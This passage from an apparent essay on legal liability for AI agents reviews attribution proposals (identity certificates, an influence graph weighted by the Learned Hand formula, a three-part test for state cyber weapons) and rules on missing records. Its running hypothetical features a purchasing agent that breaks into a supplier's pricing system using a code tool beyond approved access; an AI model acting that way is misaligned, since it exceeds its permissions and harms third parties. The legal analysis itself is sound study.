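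The certificate would work well for contracts and loans, because the other party can insist on seeing it. An agent breaking into a pricing system has no reason to show anyone a certificate, so the hardest cases would still need other evidence. Hadfield and colleagues add that companies might evade liability by using legal personhood to shift it onto agents. They report that President Javier Milei has proposed companies that would give agents legal personhood in Argentina, and that a similar proposal appeared in Delaware in July 2026.

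### Maps and separate findings

Other proposals are meant to help courts after something has gone wrong. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) propose drawing the events as a graph. Its nodes are people, organisations and AI agents, and its arrows show who influenced whom. Each arrow has a label describing the influence, such as a prompt or a design choice, and a weight of heavy, moderate or light. The AI agents bear no liability, so courts would trace the arrows back through them to people and companies.

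A court would set the weights based on the goals given to the system, the harm its developers could foresee and the quality of its safeguards. For safeguards, Mukherjee and Chang use a formula from the American judge Learned Hand, under which it is careless to omit a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. The retailer's failure to spend €30,000 on supervision that would prevent €32,000 of expected loss would therefore count against it.

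One of Mukherjee and Chang's five case studies concerns a driverless taxi operated by Cruise. In October 2023 a human-driven vehicle hit a pedestrian and threw her into the taxi's path. The taxi hit her too, and its software misclassified the collision as a side impact. The taxi then tried to pull over instead of staying where it was, and dragged her about 20 feet. Mukherjee and Chang focus on the arrow from Cruise to its software. They consider the software's response a design defect, partly because a competitor had documented that its own vehicles would brake to a full stop after a collision.

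The graph helps here because it directs attention to Cruise's design choices rather than the empty driver's seat. But this case was easy to draw because one company had designed the system, and its recall filing and an outside law firm's report had already explained the error. In a case with three firms, the lawyers would have to obtain design documents and logs before they could assign weights to the arrows, and they might then disagree about every weight.

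*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) describes a "Tripartite Attribution Framework" for cyber weapons that states deploy. It requires three findings, each proved separately: whose system carried out the operation (technical), which unit or commander deployed it (operational), and whether the commander who authorised it knew or should have known what kind of acts it would carry out (command).

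Malik and colleagues apply the framework to NotPetya, malware that caused an estimated $10 billion of damage in 2017. American prosecutors linked it to Russian military intelligence through reused code and infrastructure, which Malik and colleagues accept as technical attribution. They cannot make the operational and command findings because the decision to let it spread beyond Ukraine remains undocumented. Their result for Stuxnet is similar, since the technical evidence is strong but no record of authorisation is public.

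Separate findings could help in the garden chair case. Server records might prove that the purchasing agent broke in, while nobody could prove who had approved its access to the code tool. Under the organ rule, the first finding and proof that the retailer had put the agent to work would be enough to attribute the break-in to the retailer. The supplier would also need evidence of what someone at the retailer was directing at the time if the test were effective control.

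All of these are still proposals, and their authors report no test in a live dispute. Mukherjee and Chang applied their graph to five real cases, and Malik and colleagues applied their framework to three past operations, but both worked with hindsight and had no opposing side to challenge their findings. Hadfield and colleagues describe work on the infrastructure for identifying agents as early-stage. Blycha and colleagues list testing their registry system as an open question.

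### When nobody kept the records

A company can also try to avoid liability by keeping too few records for anyone to prove its part in the harm. The temptation is especially strong under a test of control, because a log of instructions, corrections and approvals is the best evidence that the company directed its agent. Under due diligence, a careful company has a reason to keep the log, since it may need to prove that it took care.

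Even strict liability can reward a retailer for failing to keep logs. Suppose the retailer neither supervises its agent nor keeps logs, and without logs suppliers have only a one in four chance of proving that the agent was the retailer's. Its expected damages fall from €40,000 a year to €10,000, while a retailer that supervises its agent and keeps full records still pays €38,000.

International law only partly supports the obvious remedy, which is to count missing records against the party that should have kept them. In *Corfu Channel*, Albania's failure to investigate helped prove what it knew. The International Court of Justice also accepted in 2022 that a court may apply the burden of proof flexibly when the respondent is better placed to establish the facts. But the Court repeated that it cannot presume that unavailable evidence would have supported one side. National and European law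 can go further. The Product Liability Directive, for example, presumes a defect when a company has failed to disclose evidence.

Such a rule is fairer for AI agents than it would be for militias. Fighters seldom write down what they do, but developers can design agents to record their activities automatically, as Kolt points out. A missing log is therefore usually the result of somebody's decision. A court should still excuse a company that lost its records through no fault of its own or had to delete them under privacy law.

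The law would also have to specify who keeps which records. The integrator could record how the agent used its tools, and the retailer could record its instructions and approvals. Malik and colleagues would require governments to notify legislators within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. They would attach the duty to the authorisation because, if it began only after the government had made an internal finding about the weapon, the government could avoid it by never making the finding. Similarly, a company's duty to keep records should begin when it puts an agent to work, before anyone suspects harm.

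Penalties for withholding information are a weaker substitute. Mukherjee and Chang report that Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty for failing to report the dragging fully to the American road safety regulator and a $500,000 criminal penalty for a false report. Such penalties give companies a reason to be honest with regulators, but they do not help a victim fill a gap in her evidence.

If a court presumed that the unrecorded agent was the retailer's, the retailer's expected cost under strict liability would return to €40,000, and supervising would again be cheaper. Under the effective control test, the court would also have to presume that the retailer controlled the agent. Even then, the presumption would affect only a retailer that had kept no records. A retailer that kept perfect logs but never looked at them could use them to prove that nobody had been directing the agent.
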